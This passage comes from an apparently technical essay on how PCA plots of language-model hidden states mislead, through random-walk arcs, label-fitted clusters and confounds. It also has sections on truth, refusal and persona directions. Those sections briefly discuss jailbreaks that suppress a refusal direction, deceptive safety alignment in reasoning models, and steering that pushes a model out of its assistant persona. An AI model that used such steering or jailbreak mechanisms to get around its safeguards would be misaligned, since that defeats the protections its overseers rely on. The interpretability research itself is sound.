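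#### Removing PC1

The last option subtracts each hidden state's PC1 component and leaves the rest in its original units:

$$h' = h - \big(v_1\cdot(h-\bar h)\big)\,v_1,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of PC1 and $\bar h$ is the mean. Every token remains, though the sinks may still differ from other tokens in the remaining directions. The former PC2 becomes the leading component. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, it would explain about 9% of the variance that is left.

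Delisle and Tan removed PC1 mainly to make SAEs more consistent. They ranked each SAE's features by how much worse the model's predictions were without them, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in an SAE trained from a different random start. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% did. An SAE can rebuild PC1 from many sets of features whose unwanted parts cancel, and each training run produces a different set. After they removed PC1 from the training data, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared.

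Although this method treats PC1 as a nuisance for analysis, deleting PC1 during inference made next-token predictions worse in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested.

#### The effect on a plot

The norm plot for GPT-2 Large by Ning and colleagues shows each position separately, so a very large norm at the first token affects only one point on the curve. Their PCA plots are uncentred, but centring would not have removed the influence of sinks. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean hidden state, because both point largely towards the sinks.

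Omitting the sinks from a PCA plot would let its axes show differences among ordinary tokens, although if the data are not centred, the first axis might mostly reflect those tokens' shared mean. The plot would also account for less of the variance. In Delisle and Tan's data for the smaller GPT-2, PC1 explains 3.9% of the variance once the first token is removed. PC2 cannot explain more than PC1, so a centred plot of the two shows less than 8% of the variance, compared with at least 97% before. The plot without the first token is still more informative for comparing ordinary tokens, because nearly all of the 97% reflected the difference between the first token and the rest.

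## Patterns that appear in random and ordered data

A PCA plot can still mislead after the sinks are removed. Random data can form smooth, meaningful-looking curves on the plot if the points are ordered and each is the previous point plus a random change. A token's hidden states across layers are also built up by successive changes, as are a network's weights during training. When samples are small, two groups of random vectors can look completely separate on a plot.

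### Why a random walk looks like an arc

In a random walk, each position equals the previous one plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to such a path. The paper starts from a popular way to visualise training, which is to save all of a network's weights at many training steps and plot their path on PC1 and PC2. Earlier users had noticed that these two components explain most of the variance, which could suggest that training follows a simple route.

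Here is a rough derivation for a walk of $n$ steps, each about 1 unit long, in a space with many more than $n$ dimensions.

1. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between positions $s$ and $t$ is therefore about $|s-t|$, the number of steps between them. Two walks end up in different places, but they have nearly the same shape, so PCA gives them nearly the same plot.
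2. Let $u_t$ be the coordinate of position $t$ on some component. These coordinates form an eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between positions. Summing the steps builds that matrix, and its inverse undoes the summing by comparing each position with its neighbours. Away from the ends of the walk, the eigenvector equation becomes
$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1} = \mu u_t.$$
3. A cosine solves this equation, because $\cos(a(t-1)) + \cos(a(t+1)) = 2\cos a\,\cos(at)$. The ends of the walk and the centring step restrict $a$ to $\pi k/n$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, which gives $\mu_k = 2(1-\cos(\pi k/n))$.
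4. The variance along component $k$ is proportional to $1/\mu_k$, which is about $n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$ in a long walk. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of variance for component $k$ is
$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

PC1 therefore explains about 61% of the variance, PC2 about 15% and PC3 about 7%. The first 12 components together explain about 95%, even if the space has thousands of dimensions and the steps are equally likely to go in any direction.

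The coordinate on component $k$ is proportional to $\tfrac1k\cos(\pi kt/n)$. On PC1, the walk goes from one end of the axis to the other without turning back. On PC2, it starts at one extreme, reaches the other halfway through and then returns. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the plot of PC1 against PC2 is a parabola. This parabola is a Lissajous curve, and other pairs of components give more elaborate ones.

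The walk's apparent speed along PC1 is also misleading, because its steps all have the same length. The first tenth of the steps covers about 2% of the range of PC1, while the middle tenth covers about 16%. A reader might therefore see a slow start, a rapid transition and a final period of stability.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. On the first five components, the gap between the predicted and actual curves was mostly narrower than the plotted line. The result holds for any distribution of steps with mean zero and finite covariance, even if the variance differs between directions, provided that the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps.

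#### Drift, momentum and a pull towards the centre

Real processes are rarely pure random walks, so the paper also covers some variations. If each step keeps part of the previous step's momentum, the curves stay the same, and in shorter walks the leading components account for even more of the variance. If the steps have a constant drift, PC1 aligns with the drift in a long enough walk.

A pull towards a central point changes the picture more. Suppose that each step first shrinks the current position by a fraction $\alpha$ and then adds a random step of length 1. In a high-dimensional space, this walk doesn't return to the centre. It moves outwards until the pull balances the random steps, then wanders at a nearly constant distance of

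$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the distance is about 7 units. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that, over 1,000 steps, the usual arcs were almost unchanged at $\alpha = 0.0001$ and unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$. This walk also forms a thin shell like the one Guda describes for hidden states, so a random process can produce a nearly constant norm too.

#### Comparison with real training

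The paper then compared these predictions with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The projections of its training path onto the leading components looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that PC1 explained more variance than the theory predicts, particularly late in training. The ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take this as a sign that the weights move in a consistent direction over long stretches.

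This is a good use of a null model, because the finding is the part of the plot that the random walk doesn't reproduce. The random walk produces a similar arc, so the arc is not evidence that training took a simple route. The similarity doesn't show that training was random, since the network did learn to classify images.

### Smooth data

Ordered data can give similar curves without any accumulation of random steps, as long as neighbouring points resemble each other. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. The components oscillate even though the process that generated the data does not.

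In a small experiment, Konstantin (2012) repeated each of 50 random numbers five times to make a vector with 250 entries, then created 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount, with entries that fell off one end reappearing at the other. The leading principal components of the copies were sine and cosine waves, although the original vector was a series of random steps.

Random shifting treats all positions alike, so the covariance between two entries depends only on how far apart they are. Every matrix with this property has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors. The original vector determines how much variance each wave explains, but not their shape. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a general version of this result for physical systems on a grid whose statistics are the same everywhere.

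PCA produces wave patterns from spatial data in which nearby points are similar, and people who live near each other tend to be genetically similar. Starting in 1978, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to human gene frequencies, plotted the components across continents, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. The migrations may have happened, but the waves alone are not good evidence for them.

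A turn on PC2 is common partly because PCA makes the coordinates on any two components uncorrelated across the data. If the coordinate on PC1 rises from the beginning of a path to the end, the coordinate on PC2 must change direction at least once, because the two would be correlated if it rose or fell all the way. Researchers have sometimes interpreted plots of hidden states across layers with this shape as showing two behaviours, one that builds up with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and fades, but any gradual progression would produce the same picture.

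Researchers can also introduce smoothness themselves by averaging. If each point on a plot is the average of 100 consecutive tokens' hidden states and the window moves by one token at a time, neighbouring points share 99 of their 100 tokens, so the path will look smooth no matter how abruptly the hidden states change.

### Trajectories across layers

The residual stream has the same form as a walk, because each block adds a vector to the state. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) plotted its path through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the hidden state of the last token in 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text before each attention block and each MLP block, which gives 64 points per sample. On the leading components, the hidden states followed a similar curved path from sample to sample, which they suggest reflects a structured computation.

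The similarity between samples rules out the possibility that each sample takes its own independent random walk, because those walks would head in different directions and a shared PCA would show no common arc. The blocks must therefore add something similar for every text. But these shared additions could still point in an unrelated direction at each layer, so that all the samples follow the same random walk. The average path would then be an arc, and its shape would give no information about the stages of a computation.

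Some of the paper's other measurements also look less surprising beside a random walk. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the entries of the hidden state are strongly correlated from one recording point to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in early layers and higher ones later. They describe the cosine similarity of neighbouring states as rising with depth too. In a random walk that starts at zero and has equal steps, both quantities are about

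$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}}$$

between positions $t$ and $t+1$. This exceeds 0.8 from the second step and reaches 0.99 by the 63rd. The reason is that each new step is a smaller share of the total.

A random walk with equal steps does not reproduce all of the findings, because the hidden state moved further per step in the last third of the network and changed less across attention blocks than across MLP blocks. Simulating a random walk with the measured step lengths would show how much of the remaining pattern needs another explanation.

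Fernando and Guitchounts moved hidden states to other points on the PCA plane and followed them through the next 12 blocks. After a move at layer 0 or layer 7, the states tended to drift back towards their original positions. After moves at later layers, they drifted systematically, but not back to where they started. In a random walk where the blocks' outputs did not depend on the current state, a displaced path would continue parallel to the old one, so the drift back after the early moves is evidence against that kind of walk. However, the abstract describes no comparison with a simulated walk or an untrained network. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary and leave open whether it comes from the architecture or from training.

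### Trajectories across documents and conversations

A path on a plot can also connect hidden states from separate prompts. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts with either 100 pairs of random codes or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They plotted the last token's hidden state for each prompt and joined the points in order of the answer's position. In early layers the points were tangled, but in the middle layers they spread out along a path.

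The argument about smoothness applies here, but the random-walk result does not apply directly, because no hidden state is the sum of the previous one and a new step. If moving the answer by one place changes the hidden state only slightly, PCA will tend to produce a curve, and the curve's exact shape means little. The order of the points is more informative, since the positions are not part of PCA's input.

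Lu and colleagues have better evidence than the plot for the claim that the hidden states encode position. They trained a linear probe at each layer to identify which pair or document held the answer, and tested the probes on prompts made from entirely different pairs or documents. For the pairs of codes, the best probes were almost perfect, whereas random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The probes succeeded even when the model answered incorrectly.

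Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, follow hidden states over the turns of a conversation in which a model works on a task. They record the state at the end of each user message, always at the same layer, and calculate two quantities. Temporal curvature is the cosine between consecutive changes in the hidden state. Variance slope measures how quickly the states spread out as the conversation continues. In all six combinations of task and model they compared, failed attempts had lower average temporal curvature and lower variance slopes than successful ones. Liang and colleagues interpret this as failed attempts reversing direction and settling too early on a narrow region.

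Comparison with null models may give a simpler description. In a high-dimensional random walk, consecutive steps are nearly at right angles, so the expected curvature value is about 0. If the hidden states are instead scattered independently around a fixed average, the expected value is −0.5, because an unusual state at turn 5 shifts the change into that turn and the change out of it in opposite directions.

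| Process | Temporal curvature | Variance slope, for steps or scatter of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 | 1/6 |
| Independent scatter | −0.5 | 0 |

So a negative value can occur without the model reversing its reasoning. Successful attempts might look more like a walk because more of each state carries over to the next turn, while failed attempts might look more like scatter because the latest message matters more. In that case, the two measures would partly measure the same property.

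One possible explanation for the difference between successful and failed attempts is that they contain different kinds of turns. On the airline-booking tasks, three replies to the user in a row made up 23.6% of three-turn sequences in failed attempts but only 9.1% in successful ones. Liang and colleagues also point out that failed attempts last longer and that longer paths accumulate more variance, so they align the states by turn number. This works when they compare attempts at the same turn, as they do for mathematics, but their averages over whole attempts still include late turns that short attempts never reach.

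The measures may be useful whatever causes their values. When Liang and colleagues used the measures to decide when a model should reason for longer, its success rate on a benchmark of customer-service tasks rose from 24.1% to 39.6%.

### When a curve has meaning

An arc can be more than an artefact. If PC1 rises throughout a path, PCA guarantees that PC2 turns but does not determine where. In a long random walk with equal steps, the turn comes at the midpoint. If it comes a fifth of the way through training in run after run, something must have caused it. The cause could be a real change in what the network is learning, or it could be larger steps early in training, which also make the turn come earlier. One conjecture, so far only partly proved, is that when a process goes through stages, PC1 tracks how far development has progressed, so PC2 turns at the middle of development rather than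 the middle of the elapsed time.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of an atomic nucleus, such as the energy that holds it together, from its numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each possible number. On the leading principal components, these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along it. Because earlier work had found oscillating components in data without oscillations, the paper devotes a section to whether its own components are meaningful.

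The first test keeps the first $k$ components of the vectors or hidden states, sets the rest to zero, and passes the result through the remaining layers. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the network can work from the leading components, but not that their individual shapes are meaningful. Cosine waves approximate any smooth path efficiently, so a few phantom oscillations could pass the same test.

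In phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The vectors for the proton numbers were also split between odd and even numbers. Smoothness cannot explain this split, because neighbouring numbers fall into different groups. Protons tend to pair up, which is a plausible physical cause of the split, and the standard formula for the energy of a nucleus includes a term for pairing.

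In the most direct test, Kitouni and colleagues fitted a mathematical helix to the part of the projection that looked most like one, then changed its dimensions to see how the predictions changed. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward curves in the predictions, which they link to the formula's penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. They chose that part of the projection by eye, which leaves some room for selection, but a meaningless curve would be unlikely to affect the output in such an orderly way.

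The order of the numbers along PC1 is not very surprising, because the energy rises with the size of the nucleus and placing similar numbers close together helps the network. The odd-even split and the effects of changing the helix are harder to attribute to PCA.

### Two groups of 20 random vectors

Random data can also appear to contain groups. Suppose a researcher has 20 hidden states of 4,096 entries each from each of two conditions. Every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the conditions do not differ. The researcher projects all 40 vectors onto the line through the two group averages.

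An average of 20 such numbers has a variance of 1/20, so the difference between two averages has a variance of 1/10. Over 4,096 entries, the squared length of the mean difference is about 409.6, and its length is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 4096}{20}} \approx 20.2,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of vectors in each group. The standard deviation within each group along this line is about 1. The plot therefore shows two tight clusters about 20 standard deviations apart, with no overlap.

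The groups separate because each vector helped determine the line. Each vector makes up a twentieth of its own group's average, and its dot product with itself is about 4,096, so its own contribution shifts its dot product with the mean difference by about 205. Dividing by the length of the mean difference, 20.2, gives a shift of about 10 units along the line, in opposite directions for the two groups.

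New vectors do not contribute in this way. If the researcher draws 20 more from each condition and projects them onto the same line, the two groups have about the same centre and overlap completely.

More data reduces the problem, but slowly.

| Vectors per group | Apparent gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 8,192 | 1.0 |

The hidden states of a real model vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the false gap smaller. If all the variance were spread evenly over just 100 directions, 20 vectors per group would give a gap of about 3.2 standard deviations, which would still look convincing on a plot.

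Ordinary PCA is less prone to this error because it does not use the labels. The 40 random vectors are all nearly the same distance apart, and PC1 and PC2 together explain only about 6% of their variance. A plot of PC1 against PC2 would show the two groups mixed together. The error can arise when an axis depends on the labels, as a mean difference or a probe direction does, and the plot shows the same vectors that were used to compute it.

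PCA can also mislead when it is applied to a small number of averages. After centring, five points have at most four directions of variation, so PC1 and PC2 must explain at least half of the variance, whatever the points are. Three points always lie in a plane, so two components explain 100%. If a researcher averages the hidden states within each of three conditions and applies PCA to the averages, that 100% contains no information about the model.

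### Checks and what they rule out

Each of the following checks compares the observed pattern with what would appear under a particular alternative explanation.

| Check | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Choose the axes using some inputs, then plot others | The axes fit accidents of the sample |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and repeat the whole analysis | Any division into groups would give a similar gap |
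| Shuffled order | Add the same steps in a random order and repeat PCA | The curve does not depend on the order of the steps |
| Simulated walks | Apply the same analysis to random walks with matching step lengths | Accumulated random steps produce the curve |
| Untrained networks | Run the same inputs through random weights | The architecture or the text produces the pattern |

#### Held-out inputs and shuffled labels

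Held-out inputs must be separate in whatever way matters for the claim. Two tokens from the same passage share a topic and a style, so putting one in each half of the data is a weak test. Lu and colleagues use a better one, testing on entirely different documents. A difference that passes this check extends to new inputs, but it could still be a difference in something like prompt length.

Shuffling labels is useful when there are too few inputs to set some aside. In the example with 20 vectors per group, shuffling the labels and recalculating the averages also gives a gap of about 20, so the original gap is unremarkable. The shuffled gaps typically vary by about 0.2. If the two conditions truly differed by 5 units, the observed gap would rise from about 20.2 to 20.8. That rise would be too small to notice on a plot, but large compared with the variation among shuffled gaps. On new vectors,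 the same true difference would appear as a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

For each shuffle, the researcher has to repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer. If the original analysis tried 32 layers and reported the one with the clearest separation, each shuffled analysis should do the same. If several hidden states come from one passage, they should keep a common label, or the shuffled results will vary less than they should.

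#### Shuffled order and simulated walks

To test whether an arc in a PCA plot depends on the order of a path's steps, a researcher needs to shuffle the differences between neighbouring hidden states and add them up again from the same starting state. Shuffling the hidden states themselves doesn't work, because PCA ignores the order of its inputs. Every point stays where it was, and only the lines between the points change. Shuffling the differences creates a new path with the same start, end and step lengths. If this path makes a similar arc, the original arc does not show that the steps came in a meaningful order.

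Another method shuffles each entry of the hidden state separately across all the points, then compares the explained variance before and after shuffling. Statisticians call this kind of comparison with unstructured data parallel analysis, and SOCR, a statistics teaching site at the University of Michigan, lists it as a way to choose how many components to keep. It tests whether the entries vary together more than chance would allow. The test is too easy for ordered data because shuffling also destroys the smoothness of the path. A random walk would pass, since PC1 explains 61% of its variance but only a very small share of the variance in the shuffled data.

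A simulated walk is a stricter comparison because it keeps the smoothness. It should match the data in the number of steps, their lengths and roughly how many directions they vary in. The researcher can then compare the walk with the data on explained variance, the shape of the curve and the position of its turns. If several prompts share a path, the simulated walks should also have a shared part, because independent walks would be too easy to tell apart from the data.

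#### Untrained networks

A pattern that also appears in an untrained network does not depend on anything the model learned. Delisle and Tan used untrained copies of Pythia to check for such patterns.

This check is especially relevant to plots across layers. In a network with random weights, each block adds a vector in a direction unrelated to what the earlier blocks added, so a token's path through the layers is very close to a random walk. A plot of that path in an untrained transformer should therefore also show an arc. Finding one would not prove that the trained model's arc has the same cause, because training changes both the lengths and the directions of the steps. But to interpret the trained model's arc, a researcher would need to identify a feature that the untrained model's arc lacks.

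## Plots that separate prompts, personas and models

Tests with held-out inputs and shuffled labels can show that two groups of hidden states differ by more than chance, but not what the difference represents. Two sets of prompts nearly always differ in several ways, and the leading components capture whichever difference changes the hidden states most, which may not be the one named in the plot's caption.

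| Rival explanation | How it could separate two groups | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | The recorded token is "China" in one group and "France" in the other | Record at a token that every prompt shares |
| Wording | One group has more commands or alarming words | Change the meaning but keep the phrasing |
| Length | The last token comes later in one group | Compare prompts of equal length |
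| Topic | One group is about chemistry, the other about cookery | Include both labels within each topic |
| Prompt template | Only one group has an added instruction | Use the same template for both |

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark made some of the best-known plots of this kind in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters short statements that followed a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]".

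They chose the token and layer with a patching experiment. They prompted LLaMA-2-13B to label as TRUE or FALSE the statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The replacements that mattered were over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt.

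The plots use the hidden state over the full stop, at layer 15 in this model. Each prompt contained only the statement, with no request for a label, so the clusters could not simply reflect an answer the model was about to give. In the two larger models, PC1 and PC2 separated true statements from false ones in the datasets with fixed templates.

The fixed template largely excludes wording, topic and length as explanations. The choice of the full stop also mattered, because when Marks and Tegmark used the last word of the statement instead, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. In the smallest model, comparisons between numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty".

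Another possible explanation is probability, because true sentences are often more predictable. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have used something besides probability.

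The intervention evidence is less clear on this point. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the average states of true and false statements, added it to the states of false Spanish–English translations, and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as real ones of the opposite kind. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. But the direction from likely and unlikely text also had an effect, scoring 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the translations.

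#### Negation

Truth plots for ordinary and negated statements often have different axes. Bürger and colleagues proposed a simple model of this in 2024, which Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the dataset's average, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ tracks truth in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ tracks truth in ordinary statements but reverses for negated ones. A feature for "this city and this country go together" would behave like $t_P$.

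The gap between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for ordinary statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, with lengths $g$ and $q$, the cosine between the two gaps is

$$\frac{g^2 - q^2}{g^2 + q^2}.$$

The gaps therefore point in nearly opposite directions when $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$, are at right angles when the two are equally long, and align when $t_G$ is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw these three arrangements in that order from earlier to later layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

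*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured a similar change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant. If these shares are proportional to squared length, the cosine would be about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

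A probe trained on ordinary city statements classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it mislabelled almost every negated statement. The paper attributes this to probes capturing sentence polarity, the presence or absence of "not". However, polarity alone could not separate true from false ordinary statements, so an association between city and country fits the results better. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar order when training their toy model, which first memorised individual associations and only later separated true from false linearly.

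A design with four versions of each sentence can distinguish these factors. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) paired every city with a correct and an incorrect country, each with and without "not", so every city appeared under both labels. In Llama-2, three orthogonal directions together encoded truth and polarity, and the second separated the sentences by whether the statement without "not" was true. The informative result is that a direction matched one of the factors in the design, not that there were three directions, since the averages of four conditions can differ in at most three.

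#### Other statements and other datasets

Long and colleagues show that the original plots depended heavily on matched inputs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer. For statements about cities, PC1 and PC2 separated true from false under all three instructions, and the clusters were almost linearly separable by layer 14. For two sets of varied, open-domain claims, the clusters overlapped at every layer.

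Linear probes trained on the simpler statements still had some success on the open-domain claims, so the hidden states contained some information about truth even though the plot showed no clusters. Long and colleagues suggest that differences in vocabulary and grammar dominated the variance of the longer sentences. They also took hidden states from just before the answer, which probably contain information about the word the model is going to write. A cluster of true statements might therefore reflect the upcoming answer rather than truth, an alternative explanation that Marks and Tegmark avoided.

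*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes could decode truth in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only much later for harder statements, which involved arithmetic or counting cities in a list. Adding an instruction to judge correctness also changed the direction of the probes. A plot of one layer with one prompt template may therefore show a stage of processing rather than a fixed truth direction.

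Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran a broader test in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. Probes based on the difference between the averages for true and false statements did moderately well on the type of statement used in training, but transferred poorly to other types. The probes also confidently labelled many statements about invented things as true or false.

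The low score is partly due to the test, because the researchers trained these probes only on true and false statements and added a calibration step to let them answer "neither". Still, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that separate directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which is evidence against a single axis running from true to false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the mean-difference direction had the weakest effect of the four directions they used for interventions, whereas it was usually the most effective in Marks and Tegmark's study. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed the hidden state just before the word that completes the statement, while Marks and Tegmark changed it at the end of the completed statement. A direction could matter for judging a finished claim without helping the model finish it.

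### Harmful and harmless requests

Similar plots compare requests that a model should refuse with requests it should answer. An early example, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), applied PCA to eight groups of hidden states, from harmful and harmless queries that were each run with no safety prompt and with three different ones. A safety prompt is an instruction that reminds the model to avoid harmful answers. The researchers wanted to know whether these prompts help a model distinguish the two kinds of query.

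On the plot, different safety prompts moved the queries in similar directions. This alone is weak evidence, because adding any instruction changes the template and could shift every hidden state. But the researchers also sampled 20 responses per query and measured how often the model refused. The queries usually moved partly in the direction of more frequent refusal, and the prompts also made the model refuse harmless queries more often. These results suggest that safety prompts make the model more likely to refuse in general.

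#### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a plot coloured by harmfulness may really show refusal. Telling the two apart requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared hidden states at two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, the states clustered by harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, which adds markers after the request, they clustered by whether the model refused. A plot of the same prompts can therefore group them by harmfulness or by refusal, depending on which token the researcher records.

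The template tokens also affected behaviour. Without them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-Chat-7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-Instruct-8B. Steering a model means adding a direction to its hidden states during processing. In a task designed to reverse the reply, steering with the harmfulness direction and with the refusal direction had opposite effects. This steering result is much better evidence for two separate directions than the clusters are.

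*HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that the structure it describes appears across five model families. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal direction whether or not the signal for harmfulness is present.

Some recent plots use a position where this distinction is hard to make. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the last token's hidden state from the final layer for 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts, once before the model began its reasoning and once before its final answer. It fitted a single PCA to all four groups, so they can be compared on the same axes. But the final layer is used to predict the next token, so clusters there may reflect the word the model is about to produce. By the second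 stage, the context also includes the model's own reasoning, which may differ in wording and length between harmful and benign prompts. A wider gap at that stage would therefore not by itself show that the model had become better at recognising harm.

#### Wording

Collections of harmful and harmless requests often come from different sources, so they may differ in format as well as meaning. In one test of this, *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to distinguish several collections of malicious requests from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was 99.3% to 100% on the original malicious requests but fell to between 18.0% and 37.0% on cleaned versions that controlled for patterns in the wording.

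The probes therefore mislabelled most of the cleaned requests, although their near-perfect scores on the originals would have strongly suggested that they detected harm. The paper identifies two kinds of cue: the structure and phrasing of instructions, and trigger words that often appear in malicious text. The result concerns trained classifiers, but a PCA plot of the same collections can also separate them by these cues rather than by harm.

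Models may still have a representation of harm. A probe uses whatever separates its training groups most easily, which might be phrasing even if a direction for harm also exists. The steering experiments show that some of these directions affect behaviour, but they don't fully establish whether a direction represents harm itself or the wording that usually accompanies it.

### Personas

With many groups, a researcher can apply PCA to the group averages instead of to individual hidden states. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this for the characters that a language model can play, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

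1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. A separate language model judged how fully each response adopted the role, and the researchers discarded responses that didn't adopt it sufficiently.
4. They averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all tokens of the remaining responses. Full and partial role-play had separate averages, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.
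5. They subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran PCA.

Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance. Roles such as bard and ghost were at one end of PC1, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. The models' usual Assistant character was very close to the reviewer and consultant end, but was well inside the range of the roles on the other leading components. Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 as similarity to the Assistant.

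The arrangement of roles along PC1 was nearly the same in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less consistent. On PC3, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and close to zero between either of them and Gemma. A name for PC3 therefore deserves less confidence than one for PC1.

Every role answers the same questions, so PC1 is unlikely to reflect the subject of the questions. It could still reflect the style or length of the answers. A model playing a bard uses different words from one playing a reviewer, and the averages include the hidden states of those words, so the plot can't show whether PC1 tracks the character or the way the answers are written.

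The components were nearly identical in Gemma's base version, which had no training as an assistant. This similarity seems to support the persona interpretation, and Lu and colleagues take it to suggest that the axes exist before that training. But they gave the base model text written by the version trained as an assistant, so here too, differences in the text could have produced the same axes in both.

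Steering provides better evidence. The researchers subtracted the mean of the fully role-playing averages from the Assistant's average state and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Moving hidden states away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, began to claim it was born in São Paulo. Moving them towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character. It also made base models describe themselves in more supportive and professional roles.

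The Assistant Axis and PC1 had a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. That is close for two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 leaves about half of the axis's squared length outside PC1. Lu and colleagues found the two equally effective for their interventions, but they recommend computing the axis as a mean difference in other models, because PC1 may not match the axis in every model.

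PC1 was informative here because the inputs had a dominant contrast and averaging removed much of the other variation. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. The first component of a PCA on those responses might have reflected topic or syntax instead.

The distinction between character and text also matters when researchers track the axis through a conversation. Projections stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted the position of the next response fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, so part of the movement could be a change in subject and tone. But that does not explain all of it, since earlier positions also correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to a later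 question. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers, so position on the axis does not measure harmfulness.

### Days and months

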